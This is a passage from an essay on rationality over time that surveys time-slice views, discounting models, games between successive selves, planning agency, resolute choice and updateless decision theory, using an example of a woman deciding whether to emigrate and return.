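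Hedden calls such cases "diachronic tragedies" and denies that they prove anyone irrational. He compares them to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither betrayed than that both did. Most people accept that the prisoners can end up with the worse result even if neither they nor the pair are irrational. To treat the nobleman differently, we would have to assume that his choices at twenty and sixty must meet a single standard, which the time-slice view denies.

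By itself this only shows that the two sides start from different assumptions. Hedden therefore adds an argument about what a person's options are. She ought to do something only if she can do it and believes she can, and whether it is an option must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. Someone who could ford a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can isn't irrational to look for another crossing. He argues that only the decisions a person can make now meet all these conditions, because a forty-year sequence of actions needs the cooperation of later selves.

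So what the nobleman should do at twenty depends on whether he believes his decisions will hold. If he does, he should decide to give now and not at sixty, and it would be irrational to leave the later gift open. If he believes he has no control over his older self, he can rationally give now and rationally give again at sixty. Hedden suggests that the pie buyer, by contrast, is irrational at every moment, because she can't have more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple.

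Staying at home is also a tragic sequence for Ana by Hedden's definition, since at every time in that life she would rather have gone and returned. But she doesn't believe she would keep to a decision to return, so the round trip isn't an option for her, and staying is the best she can do by her present values.

In *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, Dietz (2018) gives an example that supports judging whole sequences of choices. Someone chooses between A and B today and again tomorrow. Choosing B twice is best, choosing A twice is second best, and mixing them is bad, so it seems that she should choose B twice. But a rule that judges each choice separately requires only that she choose B today if she will choose B tomorrow, and A today if she will choose A tomorrow, so it doesn't favour choosing B twice over choosing A twice.

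Hedden could reply that the agent can decide today to choose B on both days, and that this is her best decision if she expects to follow through. If she has good reason to expect that she will choose A tomorrow, choosing B today would lead to the bad result. The two views then differ only over whether someone who can't rely on herself to this small extent is irrational or just unfortunate.

### Reasoning takes time

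Podgorski is willing to grant that what someone should believe at a moment depends only on her mental state at that moment. He denies that this is all there is to rationality, and compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any instant a flying arrow occupies just one place, so it doesn't move at that instant, but it doesn't follow that the arrow never moves. Likewise, some requirements may apply to reasoning, which takes time, even if none of them links a belief at one moment to a belief at another.

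In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie always lies about coming to parties, except that superstition makes her keep any promise she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come. The host works out whether she will, and just as he forms the belief that she will, he forgets the date. His evidence at that moment suggests that she won't. Podgorski thinks it is still rational for the host to form the belief, because his evidence supported it while he was thinking. A time-slice theorist could answer that the host's thinking was faultless but that his belief lacked support from the moment he formed it.

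A second example is harder to answer. Lightning strikes a woman halfway through an inference, and she forgets her evidence and stops. Elsewhere, lightning puts another woman's brain into the state of someone halfway through the same inference, and she finishes it. Joined together, the two halves match one person's good reasoning moment for moment, but nobody has drawn a conclusion from the evidence. This shows that reasoning needs causal links between moments, but it doesn't yet show that rationality makes demands across time, because neither woman has done anything wrong.

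Lenman makes a related point with an imaginary Professor Lucky, who forms her beliefs and decisions at random and, by a fluke, always gets them right. At every moment she believes what her evidence supports, yet she is plainly not rational. Hedden's theory is mainly about which beliefs the evidence supports. He treats whether someone holds them on a good basis as a separate question, but it is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by being rational.

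Defenders of the process view can also answer the argument from puzzle cases. Podgorski says that to judge an inference, we need to know whether its later steps came from its earlier ones in the right way, which depends on Relation R rather than identity. If so, both duplicates could finish a thought that the traveller began in New York.

Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds the particular examples unconvincing but concedes that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning. He can accept such requirements if they derive from more fundamental requirements that apply at a single time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* gives a test for whether they do. A requirement is irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any requirement that applies at a single time.

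Rationality may require people to make their plans more definite over time. Suppose Ana decides in January to emigrate within the year and leaves the details for later. She doesn't have to book a flight on any particular day, but if she reaches December without having booked one, she has made a mistake. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one norm for reasoning over time, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. He also explores whether a norm for single moments could replace it.

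One candidate would require Ana to be disposed, each day, to settle the details in time. But Hedden admits, about a similar rule for beliefs, that people can have a disposition that never shows itself, so Ana could meet the requirement every day of the year and still never book. Snedegar's paper appeared in a symposium on Hedden's book, to which Lenman and Döring and Eker also contributed. *Rationality, time and normativity* (Döring and Eker, 2017) also raised objections, and Hedden responded to all of them in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman* (2017).

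If rationality does govern reasoning and planning, a rational agent must last at least as long as it takes to finish a train of thought or carry out a plan. That is longer than a moment, but it may be much shorter than a life. Once she is abroad, Ana might decide whether to return without revisiting the reasoning she did in January.

### More than one agent at a time

Dietz considers agents that last longer than a moment but less than a whole life. If people are made up of stages, as Lewis held, they also have longer temporal parts, such as Ana from thirty to thirty-five. Dietz calls such parts subpersons. He allows that a momentary slice may be too short to be an agent, because reflection and deliberation take time, but longer parts may qualify.

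In one of his arguments, Dietz imagines a copy of Ana who comes into existence exactly like Ana at thirty, lives through five years exactly like Ana's and then vanishes. The copy would surely be an agent. The part of Ana that spans those five years is just like the copy in itself, so if being an agent depends only on what something is like in itself, that part is an agent too. He acknowledges a possible reply, based on Ted Sider's view about consciousness, that a large part of an agent doesn't count as another agent. But Dietz asks why we should then care about agency, rather than about whatever the part and the copy have in common.

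Ana and the copy may differ in what their plans achieve. The copy wrongly expects to grow old, so she would pay into a pension that she will never draw. Ana makes the same payments and isn't mistaken. But if the five-year part is an agent planning for her own old age, she is as mistaken as the copy, so it seems more sensible to say that the plans belong to the whole person.

If subpersons are agents, they may have different reasons from the person they belong to. The lifelong Ana gets her pension contributions back, but the five-year Ana doesn't. Dietz suggests that this could help explain why people neglect the distant future: the further off a benefit is, the fewer of their present subpersons will be there to enjoy it. He also describes a serious problem that Eric Olson pointed out. Ana and her present subpersons have the same thoughts and the same evidence, so it is unclear how she could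 tell which of them she is, and therefore which reasons are hers. The conflict between their reasons disappears if Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters, because Ana and her present subpersons have the same psychological links to the pensioner.

Even a single moment may contain several agents. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden (2019) observes that it is irrational for one agent to hold two contradictory beliefs, but not for two agents to hold one each. Whether such beliefs are irrational therefore depends on how many agents there are, which is unclear in some puzzle cases. After rejecting various criteria for counting agents, he concludes that there are vastly more of them than we might have thought, and that which ones are worth attending to depends on our purposes in calling things rational.

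This makes it seem less natural to treat a rational agent as a moment. Hedden originally argued that the requirements of rationality shouldn't depend on identity over time because puzzle cases leave it unclear, but identity at a time is also unclear in some cases. If we can use our purposes to pick out one agent among many at a moment, we could presumably use them to pick out a longer-lasting one too. Someone checking whether Ana drew the right conclusion from the visa rules this morning needs to consider only Ana as she was this morning, but a friend advising her on whether to emigrate has to think about someone who will live for decades.

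## Successive selves as players in a game

Economists arrived at something close to the time-slice view without taking a position on personal identity. To explain why people make plans and then abandon them, they found it convenient to treat a person at each date as a separate player in a game, with her own preferences and move.

### Who keeps to a plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone with a fixed stock to use up over a number of years, such as a sum of savings. At date τ she rates each possible spending plan C by adding up what it gives her at every date t:

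Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt

The function u measures how much she enjoys what she consumes at t. The weight λ depends only on how far t is from the date when she chooses. Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering her plan is sure to keep confirming it only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, which means that each extra year of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion.

Suppose k is 0.9. In 2030, she gives 2032 nine-tenths of the weight she gives 2031. That ratio is the same when 2031 arrives, so she divides her money between the two years as she had planned. With any other pattern of weights, the ratio between the weights of some pair of dates changes as they come closer, and she will want to revise the division.

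She can still care more about some dates than others. In Strotz's example, a man looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September, perhaps because it is his birthday and perhaps because it is soon. The birthday belongs in u because it counts the same however near it is, and the nearness belongs in λ.

The proof also requires that u, and the limits on what she can afford, stay the same whatever the date of choosing. Ana doesn't meet this condition, because remaining abroad is worth 4 if we ask her today and 9 if we ask her once she is there, and no discount rate can account for the difference. Strotz's result that people who discount at a constant rate keep to their plans holds only if their fundamental wants don't change. Writers often leave out this condition when they summarize the result.

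The best-known alternative to a constant rate is hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form gives something t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In an example from *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, someone can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so he plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so he takes the 16.

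There is evidence that people discount in roughly this way. According to UC San Diego's *Behavioural Economics*, the economist Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much they would want later in place of $15 now. Typical answers were $20 after a month and $100 after ten years, which imply annual discount rates of about 345 and 19 per cent. The questions were hypothetical, and money is awkward to ask about because someone who can borrow and save freely doesn't have to spend it the day she receives it. Answers given on a single day also can't show that anyone later changed her mind.

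Watching people revise their plans is more direct, but they may have learned something since making them. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study experiments in which people state their preferences in advance and again later. They assume that each person has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it. New information could then explain all but one kind of result, even if the person is time-consistent.

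### Naive and sophisticated choosers

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler formula that produces the same sort of reversal. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968:

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δu(t + 1) + δ²u(t + 2) + …]

The factor δ discounts at a constant rate, as Strotz's k does. The factor β, which is above 0 and at most 1, multiplies the weight of everything later than now. A person whose β is 1 is time-consistent, while one whose β is lower has what economists call present bias.

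Suppose a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 faces a task that requires effort she values at −6 and brings a benefit she values at 10 a day later. Today, she values doing the task tomorrow at 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +2, so she wants to do it then. When tomorrow comes, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so she values doing the task at −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 and no longer wants to do it.

As O'Donoghue and Rabin explain in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), economists usually model such a person as a separate "agent" at each point in time, who chooses only what to do now and leaves later choices to later selves. Her choice depends on how she expects those selves to behave. A naive chooser thinks they will share her present preferences, so she puts the task off every day, believing that she will do it the next day.

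A sophisticated chooser doesn't do the task either, but she knows in advance that she won't, and she would welcome a way to make herself do it. If she promises today to pay a friend 2 for failing to do it tomorrow, then tomorrow she will compare −1 for doing the task with −2 for failing, and do it. The naive chooser sees no need for the promise. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are a mixture. Some join savings clubs that lock up their money, which only makes sense if they distrust themselves, but people also keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lacked today.

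Foresight can make things better or worse. In one of their examples, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order. In another, she has a coupon for just one of the four films. With β = 0.5 and no other discounting, she behaves as follows.

| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
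| Writing the report | Misses the 3 | Misses the 13 | Misses the 5 |
| Using the coupon | Sees the 13 | Sees the 8 | Sees the 3 |

The sophisticated chooser reasons by backward induction, starting with the last decision. If she hasn't written the report by the third Saturday, she will have to miss either a film worth 8 that day or one worth 13 a week later. The later loss will feel like only 6.5, so she will wait. On the second Saturday, she is therefore choosing between missing a film worth 5 now and one worth 13 later, and she writes the report. Because she knows she will do this, she can go to the first film without worrying.

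With the coupon, the same reasoning leads her to give in immediately. On the third Saturday she would take the 8, because the 13 would feel like 6.5. So on the second she would take the 5, because the 8 would feel like 4, and on the first she takes the 3, because the 5 feels like 2.5. The naive chooser does better because she wrongly believes she will hold out for the 13.

Economists call the sophisticated chooser's solution an intrapersonal equilibrium. It specifies what each self would do in every situation, including those that never arise, and each self's choice is her best reply to what the later selves would do. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that backward induction always finds such an equilibrium when the number of periods is finite, and finds only one unless some self is indifferent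 between two options.

### Ana's decision as a game

Ana's decision has two players. Ana today chooses whether to go, and if she goes, Ana abroad chooses whether to return. A sophisticated Ana stays at home because she foresees that Ana abroad would remain. A naive Ana goes, expecting to return, but stays abroad.

| | Result | By her present values | By the values she would have abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
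| Naive Ana | Go and remain | 4 | 9 |
| Sophisticated Ana | Stay at home | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | Go and return | 8 | 5 |

The sophisticated Ana's result is worse than going and returning by both sets of values. This wouldn't be surprising if the players were two people. A lender may refuse a loan that would benefit both sides if repaid, because she knows the borrower won't repay it. It is more surprising if the two Anas are one agent, since she ends up with something worse than a plan that was physically open to her. Defenders of resolute choice, who think a rational person can simply carry out her plan, would say the game leaves out that option.

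The comparison with the lender isn't exact, because a borrower who is refused a loan still exists and is worse off, whereas if Ana stays at home, nobody ever holds the later values.

We also can't tell from the table whether foresight is good for Ana, because the naive Ana does better by one set of values and the sophisticated Ana by the other. O'Donoghue and Rabin usually judge a life from an imaginary date before the first decision, when the person gives all later periods equal weight. This is sensible for someone putting off a report, whose selves disagree only about how much the present matters. It doesn't settle Ana's case, because the Ana of any earlier date would presumably apply her present values.

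### Willpower as a bargain between selves

So far the selves have influenced one another only through arrangements such as promises to friends. But people sometimes stop smoking or keep to a diet with no outside help. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this as a bargain between a person's successive selves. He describes personal rules, such as never smoking before dinner, as "promises to cooperate with the individual's own subsequent motivational states". A self keeps the promise because she sees her choice as a precedent. If she gives in today, she can expect to give in next time too.

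Seeing choices as a series makes patience more attractive to someone who discounts hyperbolically. Suppose they weight a sum t days away by 1/(1 + t), and must choose between 16 immediately and 30 a day later, both today and again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. In today's choice alone, the smaller sum is worth 16 and the larger is worth 15. But over the whole series, always taking the smaller sum is worth 19.1 and always waiting is worth 20.5.

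*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that tested this. For each participant, the experimenters found two payments such that she would take the smaller one immediately rather than wait six days for the larger, but would wait for the larger if both were delayed by another ten days. They then told her that she would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time. A third switched to waiting. When the experimenters added that the present choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46 per cent waited, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 per cent waited.

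Most participants therefore preferred patience for the series as a whole, but far fewer acted as if today's choice would decide the later ones. That seems reasonable, since taking the money today doesn't prevent anyone from waiting next time. Ainslie needs to explain why a lapse today would make another more likely, and Bénabou and Tirole find him elusive on this. They suggest that people don't know how strong their will is and forget how strong a craving felt, so they judge their willpower by their past choices.

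Their model covers two days, each with a morning and an afternoon. The following numbers fit its assumptions. On Saturday morning, a smoker decides whether to try to abstain. Not trying gives her an immediate benefit of 3. If she tries, she has a craving in the afternoon. Holding out then takes an effort of 4 and brings a later benefit of 10, while giving up takes no effort and brings a later benefit of 4. Holding out is better in advance, because it adds 6 to the later benefit for an effort of 4. But the craving makes that effort feel like 5 if she is strong-willed, and she still holds out. If she is weak-willed, it feels like 6.7, which is more than the extra benefit of 6, so she gives up.

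On Sunday she decides again whether to try. Trying brings her 6 if she is strong-willed and 4 if she is weak-willed. Not trying brings an immediate 3, but temptation makes it feel like 5. She will therefore try only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that she is strong-willed. If she remembers giving up on Saturday, she will conclude that she is weak-willed and won't try.

This gives even a weak-willed smoker a reason to hold out on Saturday. A lapse that she remembers will lower the value of her Sunday by 1, from 4 to 3, while holding out feels only 0.7 worse than giving up. So she holds out if she started the weekend with at least even confidence in herself and the chance that she would remember a lapse is more than two-thirds. Her choice on Saturday affects what she will do on Sunday because it changes what she will believe about herself.

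In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the same mechanism can also do harm. If strict parents force a child to behave, the child learns nothing about her own willpower and may be less willing to test it later. And when people can't tell good excuses from bad ones, someone who fears that any exception will prove her weak may follow a rule even when breaking it would be better for her. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is how some people become misers or workaholics.

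Reputation also plays a part in *Do Expected Utility Maximizers Have Commitment Issues?* by de Font-Reaulx (2025). *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how it works. A "day" version of a person makes commitments, and a "night" version decides whether to honour them. Because the game repeats, the night version has an incentive to build a reputation by honouring them. The post points out that this requires the same two players to come back every day, although each round is supposed to be a different day.

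None of this would bring Ana home. A self keeps such a bargain to get something that later selves will provide only if they trust her. The Ana who is abroad decides only once whether to return, and she wants to stay for good, so she loses little if later selves learn that her old plans don't bind her.

### Selves who share a goal but don't trust one another

In all these games, the selves want different things at the moment of choice. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* argues that selves can also do badly when they have exactly the same goal. One of the post's characters, Dean, thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done over the week if he went to bed early, but each night he doesn't believe that the next day's Dean would use the rest to work, so he stays up working.

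The formal model has four parts.

1. At every step the agent chooses from the same finite set of actions. A utility function scores the actions, and the agent's reward is the discounted total of the scores.
2. The agent is a series of functions, one for each step. Each function, called a "temporal instance", takes the history so far and returns an action.
3. Each instance has beliefs about its successors, in the form of probabilities for which functions they will be.
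4. The agent is "locally rational" if no instance could expect a higher reward by acting differently while all the others stayed as they are.

An agent can be locally rational and do very badly. Suppose the actions are good, fair and bad, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Every instance chooses the fair action as long as all its predecessors did, and otherwise chooses the bad one. Every instance also correctly believes that the others work this way. An instance that sticks to the fair action can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One that switches to the good action gets 3 and then nothing, because all its successors will choose the bad action. So they all choose the fair action and get 10, although they would get 30 if they all chose the good one.

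Such examples are weak because the threat isn't credible. If one instance chooses the good action, the next is supposed to punish it by choosing the bad one. But the next instance would get 3 instead of 0 by also choosing the good action, and its successors would treat it no worse. Game theorists often require equilibrium choices to be best replies in every situation, including after someone has departed from the pattern. When all the selves share one goal and discount at a constant rate, this requirement rules out every such trap. If no self could gain in any situation by changing only her own choice, then no combination of changes would gain anything either, so the selves must already be following the best plan.

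The author recognises the problem but thinks the stricter requirement goes too far, since people do punish others even when doing so harms them, for instance out of vengefulness. That is true, but the trap then depends on selves who would carry out punishments that harm their own goal. A simpler explanation of Dean's trouble may be that he is wrong about what he would do after a good night's sleep.

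*On Defecting On Yourself* describes a similar trap for someone with a crippling fear of poisoned food. Testing one meal is a small burden, but testing every meal for life is a large one. She would most like to test this one meal and never worry again. But if she tests it, she gives her later selves no reason to trust that the worrying is over, so the only stable patterns are testing every meal and testing none.

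The post conjectures that a shared identity can let selves avoid such traps, filling the role that game theorists usually assign to common knowledge of rationality, in which all the players are rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on. A recovering alcoholic thinks of herself as sober and expects her later selves to do the same. She doesn't calculate how one drink would change her predictions about next month. The post compares this identity to a Schelling fence, a line so obvious that people can all respect it without negotiating. The simplest formal version would be an intention to repeat a fixed cycle of actions, much as people live by routine.

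The post doesn't prove the conjecture, and its author is still looking for a precise way to state it. Even if the conjecture is true, a shared identity wouldn't guarantee that the selves do well. The author says the instances that settle for the fair action could also share an identity, that of someone who never trusts herself.

### Who decides how many selves there are

Strotz wrote that an individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". O'Donoghue and Rabin's film-goer has one self for each Saturday, Bénabou and Tirole's smoker has one for each half-day, and de Font-Reaulx's person has two who take turns. These economists and philosophers all chose the number of selves when they set up their models, rather than discovering it by studying the person.

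The choice of how long each self lasts can change what the model predicts. The task that takes 6 in effort and brings a payment of 10 a day later was worth −1 on the day because the effort fell in the present and the payment in the future. If each self lasts two days instead of one, both can fall in the present, and the task is worth −6 + 10 = 4. The person now does it, although her β, her δ and the task have not changed. Strotz noticed a related ambiguity. In a footnote, he compares a version of his problem in which a person chooses her consumption afresh every period with one in which she chooses every second period for two periods at once, and warns that the two lead to different theories.

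The difficulty remains even when each self lasts only an instant. In *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), a mathematical paper on choice in continuous time, each point in time has its own player. But a player who controls only one instant can't affect anything. Strotz therefore gave each self control of a short interval and then let the interval shrink to zero, and later mathematicians have had to define what it means for such a self to have no reason to deviate. *Variance strikes back* (2025) reports a proof that strong equilibria, which satisfy a demanding version of this condition, don't always exist.

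That paper also covers games between several time-inconsistent people. In equilibrium, no person gains by departing from her strategy, and none of her temporal selves wants to depart from it. A mathematician must already know which selves belong to which person to write down such a game, so we can't use the game to find out whether Ana today and Ana abroad are one agent.

Abbring and colleagues prove that, in a standard model of repeated choice, observed choices alone cannot show whether a person's successive selves disagree. For any record of how often people choose each option in each situation, and any values of β and δ, some set of utilities produces exactly those choices. This holds even for β = 1, where the selves never disagree about how to weigh the future, so the same record is consistent with both conflict and agreement between selves. Economists can narrow the possibilities by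 assuming, for example, that some circumstance affects a person's future but not her present enjoyment, but even then they find it hard to estimate β and δ separately.

A unified agent may pay to have fewer options, even though the wish to restrict them looks like better evidence of separate selves. In a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, a single agent ranks menus and dislikes having to resist temptation. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example in which salad, fish and a burger have long-run values of 4, 2 and 1 and temptation values of 0, 1 and 4. She picks the dish with the highest sum of the two values, and the menu is worth that sum minus the temptation value of the most tempting dish on it.

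A menu with only salad is worth 4 to her. If the restaurant adds fish, she still orders salad, but the menu is worth 3 because she has to resist the fish. If it adds the burger instead, she orders the burger and the menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1.

The two models differ on when a diner would pay to have the fish taken off the menu. A sophisticated chooser with present bias would pay only if she expected a later self to order it, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would pay even though she knows she will order the salad. An experimenter could therefore find evidence that some people are better described as several players than as one, but that evidence would not settle whether the self who chose the restaurant still exists when the waiter arrives.

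## Plans and policies that bind a later self

An economist who models a person's choices as a game between successive selves assumes from the start how many selves there are. Some philosophers think that people settle that number themselves, through what they plan and do. If these philosophers are right, whether Ana today and Ana abroad are one agent depends partly on whether they act as one.

### One body and one life

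In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) responds to Parfit. She grants him, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes her identical to whoever will occupy her body in the future, but she thinks she has practical reasons to regard that person and herself as one agent.

Korsgaard's argument begins with the agent at a single moment. Surgeons have sometimes cut the nerves that connect the two halves of a patient's brain. Korsgaard imagines that the halves disagree about what to do and send conflicting orders to the limbs. Neither half will achieve anything until they agree, because they share one body. She adds that people who deliberate look for reasons to act on one desire rather than another, instead of just waiting to see which wins, so they have to choose on some principle that they regard as their own.

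Careers and friendships take years, so a person needs the cooperation of whoever will have her body later. Korsgaard thinks even this concedes too much, because it presupposes a present self who has reasons of her own and needs to be given a reason to cooperate. When a medical student revises for an exam, her work makes sense only as part of becoming a doctor, so she already has to identify with her future to be what she is now. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person.

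This explains well why most savers don't think of a pension as a gift to a stranger. It helps less with Ana, because her plans today are part of a life in which she comes home, while her plans once she is abroad are part of a life in which she doesn't. Her present and later selves both have reason to lead one continuing life, but they disagree about which life that is.

Korsgaard also says it matters who causes a change. A person who changes drastically through her own actions can remain the same person, while someone a surgeon alters against her will may not. Ana's case falls between these, because she chooses to emigrate and knows how her values will change, but she doesn't choose the new values for their own sake. Korsgaard notes a similar difficulty about people changed by tragedy and leaves it unresolved.

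Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, agrees that it takes effort to become one agent but denies that the body sets an agent's limits. On her account, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to reconcile a set of beliefs and values and to act on what they together support. People make such commitments for the sake of projects, and the project determines how far the commitment extends.

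Rovane's example is a philosophy department that wants a coherent doctoral curriculum. If its members just vote, they won't be able to tell a student why a course is compulsory. So they pool their thoughts about the curriculum and work out what those thoughts support. The department then deliberates as one agent, and each member's remaining thoughts belong to an agent slightly smaller than a human being. In the same way, one human life could contain several agents, and Rovane sees nothing irrational in that.

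In reply to the argument from the body, Rovane says that patients with divided brains soon recover normal coordination without thinking about it, and that other animals coordinate their limbs too. Having one body therefore makes people coordinate their movements, but it doesn't make them combine all their beliefs and values into a single view. The reply seems even stronger for selves at different times, since Ana today and Ana abroad never have to move the same arm at the same moment.

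If Rovane is right, whether Ana's life contains one agent or two depends on how far her projects extend. But then every change of mind might count as the end of an agent. Rovane could presumably answer that someone who drops a plan because her other convictions count against it is still bringing her convictions into agreement. Ana abroad would be the same agent if she treated her old reasons for returning as needing an answer, even if she then rejected them.

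### How plans connect a person to herself

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes in more detail how planning connects the stages of a life. A plan settles a question, so the person needn't keep reopening it. It also raises new questions and rules out some answers. Once Ana has decided to leave in June, she has to find a flat abroad, and she can't accept a job at home that starts in July. Each stage of the plan refers to earlier and later ones. Bratman points out that these are psychological links of the kind Locke's followers use to explain identity over time, so a person adds to her own connectedness by planning.

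Bratman compares carrying out a plan over time to two people acting together. If two friends paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly because the other intends it too, and each fits her part to the other's. Likewise, when Ana decides in January to leave in June, she expects that she will leave because she will still intend to, and in June she will see herself as carrying out her January decision. Bratman treats acting "together" with oneself as a metaphor, because he thinks there is only one agent. He rejects the idea of a bargain between selves, since the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it. A closer comparison is with the generations of builders who worked on a cathedral.

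Bratman distinguishes managing oneself from governing oneself. Ulysses manages himself well when he has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the Sirens, but he isn't governing himself while they sing. To govern herself over time, a person must also act on her own view of things at each moment.

This makes willpower puzzling. Suppose someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, but knows that once she is there she will think it better to have more. She will then have to either act against her judgement at the time or abandon her plan. Bratman's solution is that she may also care about governing her life over time, and this concern can be enough to make her favour one drink at the party. He accepts that other concerns sometimes outweigh it. For Ana, it would have to outweigh the difference between a life she scores at 9 and one she scores at 5. The drinker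 also has a reason that Ana lacks, since she knows that by tomorrow she will return to her earlier view and regret the extra drinks.

In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum argue that someone who carries out her earlier decision is acting on her own intention, because the person who decided and the person who acts are the same agent. Someone might decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch, then buy one at noon. Some philosophers worry that she is just obeying her earlier self, and they conclude that her decision must have given her a new reason to follow through. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that she would then be eating the burrito partly out of respect for a decision, when she chose it because it would be delicious. They add that a new reason wouldn't make her freer, since a mugger also gives his victim a new reason to hand over her wallet.

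That seems right about lunch, but it doesn't give Ana a reason to go home once she is abroad, because she has reconsidered and no longer intends to. If she is the same agent who made the plan, she is as free to change her mind as anyone else.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even if one would otherwise prefer something else when the time comes. If Ana is sophisticated, she stays at home because she expects to break her plan, whereas if she is resolute, she goes, returns, and gets the life she now scores at 8. A defense of resolute choice needs to explain why she should return once she is abroad and her values have changed.

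In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper explains McClennen's answer with the example of Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up when the time comes, so she considers having a dentist wire her jaw shut. Irene and Ana each have a plan, a costly way to prevent their later self from breaking it, and the option of abandoning it.

| | Carry out the plan | Prevent a breach | Abandon the plan |
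|---|---|---|---|
| Irene beforehand | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when dieting | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Ana today | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana abroad | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Ana prevents a breach by staying at home. The rankings are the same in both cases. Both Irenes prefer keeping to the diet to having her jaw wired, and both Anas prefer the round trip to staying at home. McClennen holds that when a plan serves both selves in this way, the later self has an incentive to comply. According to Piper, the later Irene knows that she has been spared something worse, and gratitude and relief can be strong motives.

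But when Irene sits down to dinner, her jaw isn't wired. She can choose between outcomes worth 3 and 5, and the outcome worth 1 is no longer possible. If gratitude makes her want to keep to the diet, her scores have changed and there is no longer a conflict. If it doesn't, the argument works only if she judges the plan as a whole and not just what she does at dinner.

Ana has even less to be grateful for than Irene, who would at least have hated having her jaw wired. If Ana had stayed at home, nobody would have held the values by which that life scores a 3.

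In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of the same book, Piper imagines that Phoebe resolves to drive a sick friend to hospital. On the day, Phoebe would rather pay for a limousine, although nothing has changed and she has learned nothing new. Piper argues that she should drive anyway, because keeping her resolution preserves a unified and coherent self, which is worth some sacrifice. Piper means coherence at each moment as well as over time. Phoebe can have both because her reasons for driving are as good as ever, but Ana would have to act against the values she now holds to be consistent with her old plan.

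Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, also draws out a consequence that McClennen accepts. Someone deciding what to do can consider what she would have resolved earlier if she had thought about it.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Updateless decision theory turns this idea into a general rule. Under most theories, an agent should pick the best act given everything she now knows. An updateless agent instead follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities she had before she learned what situation she was in. She uses what she has learned to identify which part of the policy applies, but not to choose a different policy.

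The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A man stranded in the desert without money will die unless a passing driver takes him to the city. The driver will take him only if she predicts that he will pay her a fare after they arrive. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to him, the fare costs him 10, and the driver's predictions are right 95 per cent of the time.

| Policy | If she predicts correctly (95%) | If she predicts wrongly (5%) | Expected value |
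|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | 990 | 0 | 940.5 |
| Don't pay | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |

The policy of paying is much better, and remains better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.3 per cent of the time. Once the man is in the city, though, he gets 990 if he pays and 1,000 if he walks away. If he is someone who would walk away, the driver will probably have left him in the desert, so the updateless man pays.

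DiGiovanni objects to this kind of reasoning on the basis of Hedden's time-slice view, arguing that the later self chooses only what to do now, not the whole sequence, so she has no duty to make the sequence turn out well. This starting point isn't unusual. *Aggregating utility across time*, a post, calls treating one's future self like a different agent the most popular approach to sequences of choices.

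DiGiovanni's main example is a game with two transparent boxes. A predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if it expected the player to leave the smaller sum in the other. The player can see the million and must decide whether to leave the smaller sum. DiGiovanni answers a series of imagined objections, and the same answers apply to the hitchhiker.

One objection is that the player can decide beforehand to leave the smaller sum. DiGiovanni replies that if the player can bind her later self, she should, but that merely intending to do something doesn't bind her, any more than declaring support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. The objector points out that people often get themselves to the gym by intending to go. DiGiovanni thinks this works because, once they have made the effort to set out, going on is easier than turning back. He can't imagine anything similar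 making him feel worse about taking money he can see.

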